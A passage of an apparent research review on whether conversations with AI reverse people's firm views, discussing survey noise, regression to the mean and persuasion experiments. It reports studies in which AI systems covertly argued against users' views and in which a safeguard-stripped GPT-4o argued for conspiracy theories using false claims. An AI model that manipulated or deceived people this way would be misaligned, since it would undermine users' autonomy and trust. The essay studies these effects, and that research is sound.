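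Over six months, real events can change people's views. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, asked people the same question twice, a few minutes apart, with other questions in between so that they wouldn't notice the repeat. Most of the surveys asked people to choose between two invented political candidates. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% gave a different answer the second time. The figure was close to zero when people were asked their gender, but 53% for a long-winded question about environmental regulation with a seven-point scale, where moving by a single point counted as a change.

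Jenke and King also tried improving the wording of four national election questions, but this made no clear difference. They think choice itself is partly random. In one experiment, they told people that candidate A had a three in four chance of being better than candidate B, then asked them to vote for four separate offices. Voting for A every time was the best strategy, yet 45% split their votes.

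In all of these explanations, people change their answers without changing their minds, so it matters little for counting reversals which one is right. An AI study that asked such a question before and after a ten-minute chat could find that a fifth of its participants had switched sides, even if the chat was unrelated to the question. But few people feel strongly about invented candidates, and answers are more stable when people care about the subject. Converse found that people who had brought up a subject without prompting gave much more consistent answers about it.

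### Changes that last

Two interviews can't distinguish a person who has changed her mind from one who gave a stray answer. A third interview helps, because a real change should still be there. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used this idea on 183 items from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Its panels between 2006 and 2014 each had three interviews over four years. They predicted a person's third answer (y₃) from the first two:

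Expected y₃ = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

Here α is a constant, β reflects how consistently people answer, and φ is the share of the prediction that comes from the second answer. If people have settled dispositions and their answers only vary around them, both earlier answers are equally informative and φ is 0.5. φ rises towards 1 if people update their views and the changes last, because the second answer is then more informative. Most estimates of φ fell between 0.5 and 0.6, and about 40% of the items showed no evidence of lasting change.

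One of Kiley and Vaisey's examples is whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of these changes had been random fluctuations, about half of the 257, or 129, would have repeated the new answer at the third interview. But 147 did, so they find evidence of lasting change in only about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample.

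That is probably an undercount, because the 129 include some people who really changed their minds. If every real change lasted and half of the wobblers repeated their new answer by chance, there were about 37 real changes, or 1.6% of the sample. Kiley and Vaisey estimate that under 1% of people changed lastingly over two years on most items, and at most 5% on any item. The same correction would roughly double those figures. Spread evenly, 1% to 2% over two years is one to three people in 1,000 every three months. This is about the closest the evidence gets to a base rate for the vegetarian. The rate for firm views is presumably lower, since these figures include people who started with weak ones.

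But lasting changes are not spread evenly. Answers to all six questions about gay rights showed some lasting change, in years when leading politicians were changing their own positions. On several other subjects, including whether people can be trusted, the evidence of lasting change came entirely from adults aged 30 or younger. As a corrective to studies of short panels, *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) draws on six long-running panels and points to growing evidence that attitudes and values change after major life transitions. People may well turn to a chatbot during a divorce or after a death in the family, when their views would be more likely to change anyway.

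### Leaving a religion or a party

People who leave a church can lose friends and family, a risk they don't face when changing a survey answer, but leaving is still common. Alper, Tevington and colleagues (2025) report in *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?*, written for the Pew Research Center, that 35% of US adults have left their childhood religion, including 20% who now have no religion and 10% who have joined a different one. Rates vary a good deal between countries. The Washington Times (2025), citing another Pew survey, reported that half of all adults in South Korea have left their childhood religion.

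These are lifetime figures, so comparing them with a three-month count would be misleading. Most Americans who leave their childhood religion do so by the age of 30. Even if all 350 leavers in every 1,000 people had left between the ages of 15 and 30, only about two would have left in an average month. Many of them also had no firm view to abandon. Among people who left their childhood religion, 38% said a major reason was that it wasn't important in their lives, and 38% said they had gradually drifted away. The lifetime figures also miss anyone who left and later returned.

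Party loyalty is one of the most stable things that political scientists measure. In Converse's data it was far steadier than any opinion on policy. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) cites a large study in which party affiliation held steady over almost four decades. Kiley and Vaisey add that when people do switch parties, the change is unusually likely to last. They suggest that outside support helps, since someone who changes party may have to change her public registration, and someone who starts going to church makes friends there. Such support can therefore keep a reversal in place after the influence that caused it has ended.

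### How noise imitates a reversal

Suppose someone's settled agreement with a statement is 60 out of 100. Their answers vary around 60 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two thirds fall between 50 and 70. About 16% will fall below 50, and each of those will look as if the person switched sides. The table gives the share of answers that fall below 50 when nobody changes their mind.

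| Settled view | Standard deviation of 10 | Standard deviation of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 16% | 31% |
| 70 | 2.3% | 16% |
| 80 | 0.13% | 6.7% |
| 85 | 0.02% | 4.0% |

With the smaller scatter, someone whose settled view is 85 crosses the midpoint by accident about once in 4,300 answers. Counting only reversals of firm views, rather than all midpoint crossings, is therefore a good idea because it removes most of the noise. But doubling the standard deviation raises the rate of accidental crossings at 85 from 0.02% to 4%, which could easily exceed the effect researchers are looking for. Researchers can only find out how much the answers to a particular question scatter by asking it repeatedly.

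### Why extreme answers drift back

The table also assumes that researchers know each person's settled view, but they usually have only one answer from each person. Some people who answer 80 or above hold a milder view and happened to answer high that day. Suppose 1,000 people have a settled view of 60 and 100 have a settled view of 85, and each person's answers vary around their settled view with a standard deviation of 10. On the first survey, about 23 of the milder group and 69 of the firmer group answer 80 or above, so 92 people seem to hold a firm view. When those 92 answer again, about 4 fall below 50, nearly all of them from the milder group. The apparent reversal rate is 4%, even though nobody has changed their mind and the rate for people whose settled view is 85 is only 0.02%.

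The average rating of the 92 also drops, by almost ten points. This is regression to the mean: a group selected for extreme scores tends to score less extremely next time, because some members' first scores were extreme partly by chance. Asking about certainty or importance should screen out some of these people, as should asking the question twice before the conversation, on different days. If only people who answer 80 or above both times count as firm, the false reversal rate in this example falls from 4% to about 0.2%.

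*Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018) describes an experiment that found something like this drift. Wolfe and Williams asked psychology students whether spanking is an effective way to discipline children, and invited back those who had answered near either end of a nine-point scale. Seven to eleven weeks later, 128 of them read a one-sided text on the subject. On a scale where 1 is the most extreme view and 5 is neutral, students whose text opposed their view moved from 2.23 to 4.02. Those whose text supported their view also moved towards the middle, from 2.06 to 2.48.

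An agreeable text is unlikely to make students less sure of their views, so regression to the mean is the more plausible explanation, although some students may really have changed their minds over those weeks. Without the group that read an agreeable text, a reader would attribute the whole 1.79-point shift to the opposing text, when about a quarter of it may have been drift. In a repeat of the study with 117 students, the drift after an agreeable text was smaller and could have been due to chance.

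Regression to the mean is especially hard to separate from persuasion when an AI system always argues against a person's starting position, as the chatbot did in Teng and colleagues' study of moral judgments, because both shift the person's answers in the same direction. If the system instead pushed half of the participants further towards the extreme they started from, regression would shift their answers the other way, and researchers could distinguish the two effects.

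### Why asking people afterwards fails

Asking people only after a conversation whether their views had changed would be much simpler than also surveying them beforehand, but it could miss most of the change. Wolfe and Williams asked students for their current view of spanking, then asked them to recall the answer they had given at the start of the semester. Those who had read an opposing text had moved by an average of 1.79 points, from 2.23 to 4.02, but they remembered their original answer as 3.58, a move of only 0.44. In the repeat, students remembered moving by 0.44 points when they had moved by 1.74.

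Wolfe and Williams discuss Ross's 1989 theory that people reconstruct an old attitude by starting from their present one and asking themselves whether they are likely to have changed. On this theory, someone who thinks of herself as consistent will underreport a reversal, while someone who believes that a chatbot transformed her life might exaggerate one. A similar problem affects the Pew research, in which people who had left their childhood religion were more likely to describe their religious upbringing as negative. Alper and colleagues note that bad experiences may have driven people out, but that those who left may also look back more harshly.

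Most of the students had no children and probably no strong commitment on spanking, so their memories may be worse than those of people with more at stake. The vegetarian probably wouldn't forget that she gave up meat for twenty years, but she could easily forget how sure she had been.

Research on choice blindness, the failure to notice that an outcome doesn't match one's own choice, has produced stranger results. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale. Some were general principles and others were current controversies, such as government surveillance of email. When people turned the page over, a hidden, lightly glued slip of paper stuck to the back of the clipboard, which left two of the statements with the opposite meaning beside unchanged ratings. The researchers then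 asked them to read out some of their answers and explain them.

Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversed answer as their own, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. People with more extreme ratings were more likely to notice a reversal, but participants still missed 31% of the reversals of ratings at the very ends of the scale. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no more likely to notice than the rest.

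It doesn't follow that half of these people had no moral views or had abandoned them, since they accepted what looked like their own handwriting during a short interview with a stranger. Strandberg and colleagues found that false feedback of this kind can lead to lasting changes in political attitudes. But Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues found no change in voting intentions in their Argentine study, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017). Their participants were also less confident in the altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration, so some trace of the original opinion seems to have survived. For someone investigating a chatbot, a user's fluent explanation of her new view is therefore poor evidence of how she came to hold it or what she thought before.

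### What a comparison group has to match

Researchers therefore need a rating from before the conversation and a comparison group equally subject to noise, drift and ordinary changes of mind. Both groups have to answer about the same topic, because opinions can change in different ways even on topics that look similar. Americans' views on gay marriage and marijuana legalization both shifted considerably, but Kiley and Vaisey found that many individuals had changed their views on marriage, while the change on marijuana came mainly from younger generations replacing older ones. Both groups also have to be measured over the same dates, not just for the same length of time. For confidence in the executive branch of the federal government, φ was 0.95 in the panel that spanned a change of president and 0.57 in the one that fell entirely within Barack Obama's presidency.

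The groups' initial views also have to be equally strong, as measured by the same cut-off and the same number of earlier ratings, since a group chosen on one answer will drift more than a group chosen on two. The questions should have the same wording and order. Zaller and Feldman describe a Cold War experiment in which 37% of Americans would admit communist reporters to the United States, compared with 73% of those who had first answered a question about letting American reporters into Russia.

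Randomly assigning people to groups after the first survey controls for topic, period and starting strength, as long as both groups then get the same questionnaire. A good comparison group is much harder to find for ordinary users, who decide for themselves when to open a chatbot and what to talk about. Even a perfect match corrects only the overall reversal rate. If 5% of users and 4% of the comparison group reverse a firm view, four out of five users who seem to have reversed would have done so anyway, and an investigator could not know which ones before reading their transcripts.

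## How often do conversations with AI reverse firm views?

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct figure so far. Among people who opposed a policy stance before talking with an AI system, 48% supported it afterwards, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with different groups of human persuaders. The 48% includes people who were only mildly opposed, and participants gave their ratings as soon as the conversation ended. It therefore isn't directly comparable with the panel evidence, which suggests that perhaps one to three people in 1,000 lastingly change a given view in an ordinary three months.

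### What the 48% counts

Participants first rated their agreement with one of ten stances on UK policy. Their score, from 0 to 100, was the average of their answers to three questions. A platform then matched them at random with an AI system or a human persuader, without telling them which, and the two exchanged text messages for a median of 14 minutes. Afterwards participants rated the stance again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic.

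The human persuaders included members of the public, professional canvassers, and competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international tournament. The debaters had three weeks' notice, paid preparation time and a chance to earn cash bonuses. The AI systems moved ratings by about 14 points relative to the control group, averaged over everyone, including people who already agreed. Members of the public moved ratings by about 5 points, canvassers by 7 and debaters by 8. The debaters' effect rose to 10 points after they practiced with the AI that had outperformed them.

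Participants were randomly assigned to conversation partners, so survey noise should carry answers across the midpoint about equally often in every group. The 14 to 24 percentage points of additional crossings with AI persuaders, compared with human ones, therefore reflect the AI's greater persuasiveness. The 48% includes some people who would have crossed after small talk, partly through regression to the mean, which averaging three questions reduces but doesn't remove. Estimating the share who crossed because of the AI's persuasion would require subtracting the share of opponents in the control group who crossed.

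The choice of topics probably raised the figure too. Hackenburg and colleagues let the debaters vote for the stances they expected to argue most persuasively, and all the other persuaders argued for the same stances. People are likely to change their minds more easily on these issues than on an average policy, let alone on whether it is wrong to eat meat.

The larger problem is that the 48% is compatible with almost any number of reversals. Suppose 1,000 opponents are spread evenly between 0 and 50, and the 400 at 20 or below also meet the condition of certainty or importance, so they count as firm opponents. If the conversation moves everyone up by 24 points, 480 people cross the midpoint, but they all started above 26, so no firm opponent has reversed. If the conversation instead wins over 48% of people completely, wherever they started, and leaves the rest unmoved, 480 people again cross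 the midpoint, but 192 of them were firm opponents. The actual share of firm opponents who reversed presumably lies between these extremes.

Strong opposition may have offered little protection. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points among those at the 75th. Part of this difference may arise only because people who already agree have less room to move up.

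The experiments suggest that the 48% came from the AI making far more arguments than the debaters, rather than from some sinister technique. The AI wrote 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' speed and message length, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

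### Conspiracy believers

An earlier experiment comes closer to measuring reversals of firm views. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 then argued against it, addressing each person's own reasons. Belief fell by about 20% on average. In the first of the two main experiments, participants' average belief started above 80 out of 100. After the conversation, about 27% were below the midpoint, compared with about 2% of a control group that talked with the AI about something unrelated.

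The excess is therefore about 25 percentage points. This counts people who crossed the midpoint, not reversals of firm views, but because the average starting rating was above 80, many of those who crossed must have started with high ratings. Costello, Pennycook and Rand also found that belief fell even among people whose theories were deeply entrenched and important to their identities. But a 20% fall takes someone from 95 to 76, which leaves them a believer.

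This is probably the best evidence that a short conversation with an AI system can reverse the firm views of an appreciable number of people. It is less clear how far this extends to other commitments. A conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, and evidence can show that it is wrong. The vegetarian's belief that eating meat is wrong depends only partly on facts about farming, so the same kind of argument might have much less effect on her.

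Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether AI could also talk people into conspiracy theories. In the first of four experiments, 1,092 people each picked a theory they were unsure about, with an average belief of 55. A version of GPT-4o with almost all of its safeguards removed then argued for or against the theory. Belief rose by an average of 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by an average of 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference in size between the two shifts could easily be due to chance.

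The averages hid a difference between the groups. Arguing against a theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while arguing for it moved only 7% that far. Most people the AI talked into a theory came to think there might be some truth in it, while a smaller group it argued out of one gave it up almost entirely. This supports the part of the proposed measurement that counts individuals whose views moved a long way.

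None of these people can have reversed a firm view, because only people who were uncertain could take part. Costello and colleagues also had no control group that talked about something else, because earlier control groups had shown essentially no change in belief. That is a fair reason when measuring average change, but not when counting how many people crossed from belief to disbelief. If someone's settled view is 55 and their answers vary with a standard deviation of 10, about 31% of their answers fall below 50. A group of such people could show no average change while nearly a third of them seemed to disbelieve the theory.

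Researchers who use a cut-off on a rating scale to identify firm views would also need to ask how long each person has held the view. One participant started at 49 on whether the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behavior. The rating rose to 99 after a conversation in which GPT-4o argued for the theory, then fell to 10 after a second conversation in which the AI corrected the false claims it had made. Going from 99 to 10 would count as a very large reversal, but the participant had formed that conviction only minutes earlier, and a cut-off would treat it the same as one held for twenty years.

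### Voters and everyday controversies

Political loyalties are a harder test of AI persuasion because people rarely change them. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which chatbots argued for candidates in national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, conversations of about six minutes moved support in the US experiment by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. Even people with strong partisan identities shifted, and the chatbots were particularly effective with supporters of the other side, such as Trump supporters, who came to view Kamala Harris more favorably.

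A four-point shift is large by the standards of political advertising and might matter in a close election, but it is slight for an individual voter. A Trump supporter who rated Harris at 10 and now rates her at 14 has not reversed their view. An average of four points could also come from 5% of voters moving 80 points while everyone else did not move, but PsyPost describes opponents' views as softening, which sounds more like many small shifts than a few conversions.

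AI influence can also make people less confident in a view without changing it. In the experiment behind *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an AI system tried to strengthen or weaken people's stated views on subjects like housing and immigration, or talked about something non-political. The conversations lowered people's confidence in their views by about four percentage points, but there was no sign that they could raise it. Confident people may have had little room to become more confident, or it may be easier to raise a doubt than to settle one.

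A count of reversals would miss this loss of confidence, and the loss could distort later counts. Suppose a chatbot makes a committed pacifist less sure of her pacifism in March and argues her out of it in June. A researcher who first surveyed her in May would record a weakly held view that later crossed the midpoint, which is not a reversal by the definition used here. When people use the same system for months, researchers need to compare their later views with the ones they held at the beginning, however many surveys have come in between.

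In other experiments, people changed their minds only a little. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) assigned each of 266 people one of 50 everyday controversies, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Some debated it for at least ten minutes with a version of GPT-4o that took the opposite side. Others read a single opposing statement and could search the web. On a five-point scale, answers shifted in either direction by an average of 0.75 points in the reading group, 0.87 among those who debated an ordinary chatbot, and 0.93 among those whose chatbot knew their background and earlier opinions.

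Most of the movement therefore happened without any conversation. Some of it was probably noise, which does not cancel out when researchers count movement in both directions, and some was presumably caused by the opposing statement. Only 7 of the 166 people in the chatbot groups, about 4%, moved far enough to swap positions with the chatbot. Six of the seven had the personalized version, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance.

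Hackenburg and colleagues' 48% and this 4% measure slightly different events, because swapping positions with a chatbot is a stricter test than crossing a midpoint. The chatbots also behaved very differently. Hackenburg and colleagues told theirs to persuade people by giving them large amounts of information, the most effective strategy they knew. Jiang and colleagues' chatbots moved toward users' positions during the debate, by 1.19 points in the ordinary version and 1.48 in the personalized one, which is further than the people moved. A system that tends to agree with its users will not often reverse their views, although it may harm them in other ways.

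### Moral judgments

In an experiment by Teng and colleagues in Hong Kong, average ratings of immorality fell from about 7.5 to 7.0 out of 9 after five-minute conversations. The views involved were not very firm to begin with, so the result bears less directly on the vegetarian than it might seem to. Teng and colleagues chose eight scenarios that people in a pilot study had found moderately immoral, so that the ratings had room to move either way. In one, a manager promotes his relative despite her poor performance, and in another a teammate passes the ball only to his close friends. Average confidence in the pilot judgments ranged from 3.6 to 5.5 on a nine-point scale.

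Regression to the mean would have moved ratings in the same direction as the chatbot did. As a control, Teng and colleagues had the same participants rate four other scenarios before and after chatting about neutral subjects, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. The average rating for those scenarios hardly changed, from 5.58 to 5.55.

This comparison doesn't rule out regression to the mean, because the two averages cover different kinds of scenarios. The 7.5 is the average for scenarios that participants had rated above 5, while the 5.58 is the average for all the control scenarios, where drifts towards the middle from high and low ratings would largely cancel. A fairer comparison would use only control scenarios that started above 5. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses excluded regression to the mean. Regression should also be weaker than usual immediately after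 a conversation, since people can probably remember a rating they gave five minutes ago. Some of the half-point shift is therefore likely to be real.

For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built one chatbot that argued from moral rules (deontology) and another that argued from consequences for overall well-being (utilitarianism). In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots before judging it again.

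Lyu and colleagues used a statistical method that estimates a person's rule-based and consequence-based tendencies separately. The rule-based chatbot strengthened people's rule-based tendency and barely changed the other, and the consequence-based chatbot did the reverse. By the end of the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the rule-based tendency and 0.98 on the consequence-based one, which are large effects. The study had no group that answered the dilemmas twice without a chatbot, but the two groups started out alike and both took the test twice, so practice can't explain why they moved apart.

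It would be hard to call any of this a reversal. The two tendencies are not opposite ends of one scale, so a person can become more concerned with consequences without caring any less about rules. But such a change could affect a commitment later. If the vegetarian thinks that killing animals is wrong whatever the benefits, a chatbot that got her into the habit of weighing benefits might make that view easier to change without ever mentioning meat. In a second experiment, Lyu and colleagues found that the shifts in moral tendencies carried over into how people judged social and political policies.

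### From the laboratory to ordinary use

In most of these experiments, researchers paid people to sit through a conversation in which the AI tried to change their minds, whereas ordinary users can change the subject or close the window. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) describes a field experiment that measured how much difference this makes. Its 3,160 participants had access to a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second and third groups had an unmodified chatbot, and the third group then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

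Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. Kalla equates these effects with shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points on a policy question with only two possible answers. Changing answers on such a question means switching sides, so the effects correspond to a net switch of roughly 10 and 210 people in 1,000. Like the 48%, these figures include people with weak views.

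The experiment doesn't show why the covert version had so little effect. People may resist arguments slipped into a conversation about something else, or they may seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot and so have given it few chances to argue. If the second explanation is right, covert persuasion could have more effect on subjects such as health, relationships and personal worries, which people do discuss with chatbots and where their commitments are likely to come up. The vegetarian talked about farming and nutrition every evening for a week. If her chatbot had a hidden aim, she gave it far more opportunity to influence her than someone who mentions tax policy once a month would.

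Everyone in the experiment used a chatbot, so the comparison shows how much a covert instruction to persuade adds to ordinary use. It can't show whether ordinary use changes people's views.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion to democracies. Others have reached similar conclusions from what has happened outside experiments. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if every political campaign and intelligence agency has access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, and that there is no evidence of them. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) also thinks that real-world influence may be harder to achieve than the experiments imply. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to get people to spend 14 minutes in a text debate without paying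 them.

This is a strong argument against expecting AI to swing elections by conversation alone, but a weaker one against expecting it to reverse individual convictions. Analysts study elections closely, so they would probably notice a large effect on voting. But nobody tracks how many vegetarians start eating meat after talking with chatbots, so a few thousand could have done so without anyone knowing.

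### Ratings and behavior

People's actions can reveal a change in their views, as when a vegetarian's friends see her eat a steak. Most AI persuasion experiments record only what people say about their views, but a few have also tested what people do.

In one of these, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and a chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, talking with an AI system raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent years raising money for that charity. AI can clearly persuade people to give small sums, but hardly anyone opposes Save the Children, so the donors had no opposing conviction to give up.

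*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which nearly 15,000 British adults talked with AI models for about seven minutes on average. The experiments used real petitions on subjects that included nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organization behind the petition. Compared with people who had a neutral conversation, those the AI tried to persuade were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

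The AI conversations that changed opinions most were not generally the ones that produced the most petition signatures. In the first experiment, which tested 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, the correlation between effects on support for a petition and effects on signing was 0.05. In the second, which compared eight persuasion strategies, it was 0.18. Giving people information about the issue was one of the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures. It raised the signing rate by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the AI combine all the other techniques.

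These correlations compare groups, so they don't show whether the people who changed their minds were more likely to sign. With only 15 groups in one experiment and eight in the other, a moderate relationship could also have gone undetected.

In a further analysis, attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. The AI's largest effect on behavior was thus to get people to act on views they already had. This makes petition signing a poor measure of reversals. Someone may show a sudden burst of activism after a week with a chatbot without having changed their mind, or form a new opinion without acting on it.

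Conduct is an imperfect test of whether a reversal is real. If a man tells a survey that he no longer believes in his church's teaching but still attends every Sunday, he may have changed his mind without finding the courage to leave, or his answer may have reflected a passing doubt. Anyone counting reversals would need to decide in advance whether to require a change in conduct. Requiring one would exclude much survey noise, but also everyone whose circumstances keep them from acting on their new views.

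Signing a petition takes a couple of minutes, and the donation cost at most a pound. Giving up vegetarianism after twenty years means changing daily habits and explaining the decision to friends. Hackenburg and colleagues mention dieting among the higher-stakes behaviors that future research should examine, so these experiments cannot predict whether the vegetarian would eat steak after talking to an AI.

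### Shifts, crossings and reversals compared

The table separates the three outcomes. All results are immediate except those from the eight-week experiment. The results are not directly comparable because the scales, topics and instructions to the AI all differed.

| Study and subject | Average shift | Midpoint crossings | Reversals of firm views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues: UK policy | About 14 points out of 100 | 48% of opponents, including crossings due to noise | An unknown share of the 48% |
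| Costello, Pennycook and Rand: conspiracy theories people believed | Belief fell by about 20% | About 27%, against 2% in the control group | Probably many, since the average start was above 80 |
| Costello and colleagues: theories people were unsure about | 12 to 14 points out of 100 | Hard to interpret, since people started near 50 | None possible |
| Lin and colleagues: US candidates | Nearly 4 points out of 100 | Unclear from the average | Probably few |
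| *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* | Confidence fell by about 4 points | Does not apply to confidence | Does not apply to confidence |
| Jiang and colleagues: everyday controversies | 0.87 to 0.93 on a five-point scale, against 0.75 without a chatbot | 7 of 166 people swapped positions with the chatbot | At most a few of the 7 |
| Teng and colleagues: moral scenarios | About half a point out of 9 towards leniency | Neither group's average crossed | Probably few, since the scenarios were chosen as moderate |
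| Lyu and colleagues: moral tendencies | Groups differed by 0.90 to 0.98 standard deviations | No midpoint to cross | Does not apply |
| Kalla: one open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | Equivalent to 21 percentage points, net | An unknown share |
| Kalla: eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 standard deviations | Equivalent to 1 percentage point, net | An unknown share |

Researchers could fill in some of the last column without a new experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues measured each person's attitude before and after the conversation and have published their data. Anyone could compare how many of the people who started at 20 or below finished above 50 after talking with an AI system, a human persuader or the neutral chatbot. Jiang and colleagues asked participants how confident they were in their first answer, so their data could show whether any of the seven people who swapped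 positions had been confident in that answer.

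## How long do the changes last, and what does that show?

Most of the effect of a persuasive conversation with AI seems to fade within a year, but some remains. The longest follow-up comes from the UK policy experiments in which 48% of opponents changed sides. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), an updated account of those experiments, reports that 2,782 participants rated the same stances again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations.

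Retention is the effect measured later divided by the effect immediately after the conversation. Each effect is a difference from a control group. Among the people who returned, AI had moved ratings by 12.9 points more than a neutral chat did. By September the difference was 1.9 points, which the paper reports as 14% retention. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, or 5% retention, and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

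These percentages are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for AI's later effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so AI's retention could be between about 3% and 26%. The human persuaders' retention could also be as high as 26%. There is no sign that AI's effects faded faster than the human persuaders' effects, but they may not have faded more slowly either.

The effect on behavior did not appear to last. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, participants received another £1 and chose how much to give to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the professional canvassers had a detectable effect on this second donation.

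Researchers need a control at the later measurement too, because views drift anyway. Teng and colleagues describe the shifts in their moral judgment study as growing stronger over two weeks. Where the chatbot argued for leniency, ratings had fallen by 0.50 points right after the conversation and by 0.67 at the follow-up. But ratings of the control scenarios had also fallen, by 0.03 and then 0.20. Subtracting these leaves an effect of 0.47 both times, so about 100% of the effect lasted, but it did not grow. Where the chatbot argued for strictness, the corrected effect was still about a fifth larger at the follow-up than right after the conversation, though only 26 people contributed to that result.

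### Earlier follow-ups

Few researchers check whether the effects last. Wardle, Brown and Scales observe in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (2026) that most studies treat persuasion as a short-term change in attitude between two surveys. The results of existing follow-ups differ a good deal.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, an earlier study of British political opinions, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. Lin and colleagues contacted the American voters in their study again more than a month after the conversations and concluded that slightly over a third of the effect had persisted.

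The voter figure differs from retention as defined above. Lin and colleagues compared how far each participant had moved right after the conversation with how far the same person had moved by the follow-up. On average, each point of immediate movement went with 0.34 points of movement at follow-up. This method can detect persistence that a comparison between groups would miss, but in their supporting simulations, the conversation causes all of the immediate movement. In a real survey, some of that movement is noise or the person's own second thoughts. When they compared the groups directly, 26% of the effect on candidate preference remained, which was not distinguishable from zero.

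Their results on voting intentions illustrate how erratic retention becomes when effects are small. Compared with a chatbot that argued for the other side, the pro-Harris chatbot initially raised the share of people intending to vote for Harris by 3.06 percentage points, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's share by 2.22. At the follow-up, the differences were 2.97 and 0.04. Nearly all of the first effect appeared to last and the second appeared to vanish, a difference more likely due to chance than to anything about the candidates.

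Conspiracy beliefs are the main exception. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found no significant change in belief between the end of the conversation and either the ten-day or the two-month follow-up. If the result holds up, many of the believers who dropped below the midpoint of the belief scale were probably still below it two months later.

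A University of Waterloo thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), has more follow-ups than any of these. GPT-3.5 argued for a legal market in kidneys, and participants rated the idea again after one, seven and eighteen weeks. According to the abstract, the overall change from participants' starting views persisted at eighteen weeks. A control group wrote a paragraph about their opinion instead of talking with the chatbot. The difference between the two groups was significant after one week but not after seven or eighteen. Going by the standardized effects, about 60% of the initial difference remained after one week and roughly a third at the later two follow-ups.

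| Study | Subject | Time since conversation | Share of effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | Leniency in moral judgments | 2 weeks | About 100% |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | UK politics | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues | US candidates | Over a month | 26%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | Conspiracy theories people believed | 2 months | Nearly all |
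| *Durable attitude change using active processing* | Kidney markets | 18 weeks | Roughly a third, not distinguishable from zero |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | UK policy | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

Other kinds of change can also last for weeks. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) describes conversations meant to make people more willing to accept that they might be wrong, and reports that the effect had not faded after 14 days (a retention ratio of 1.02). The loss of confidence reported in *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* lasted for up to 21 days. A chatbot that made the vegetarian less sure of herself early in the month could therefore have made her easier to persuade at the end of it.

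On political subjects, the effects appear to fade quickly at first and then slowly. If 40% of an effect survived each month, only about 0.01% would remain after ten months, but Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that 14% remained. The comparison is rough because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different AI models and issues. Still, the kidney market results follow the same pattern, which suggests that each average combines a large change that disappears within weeks and a smaller one that hardly fades.

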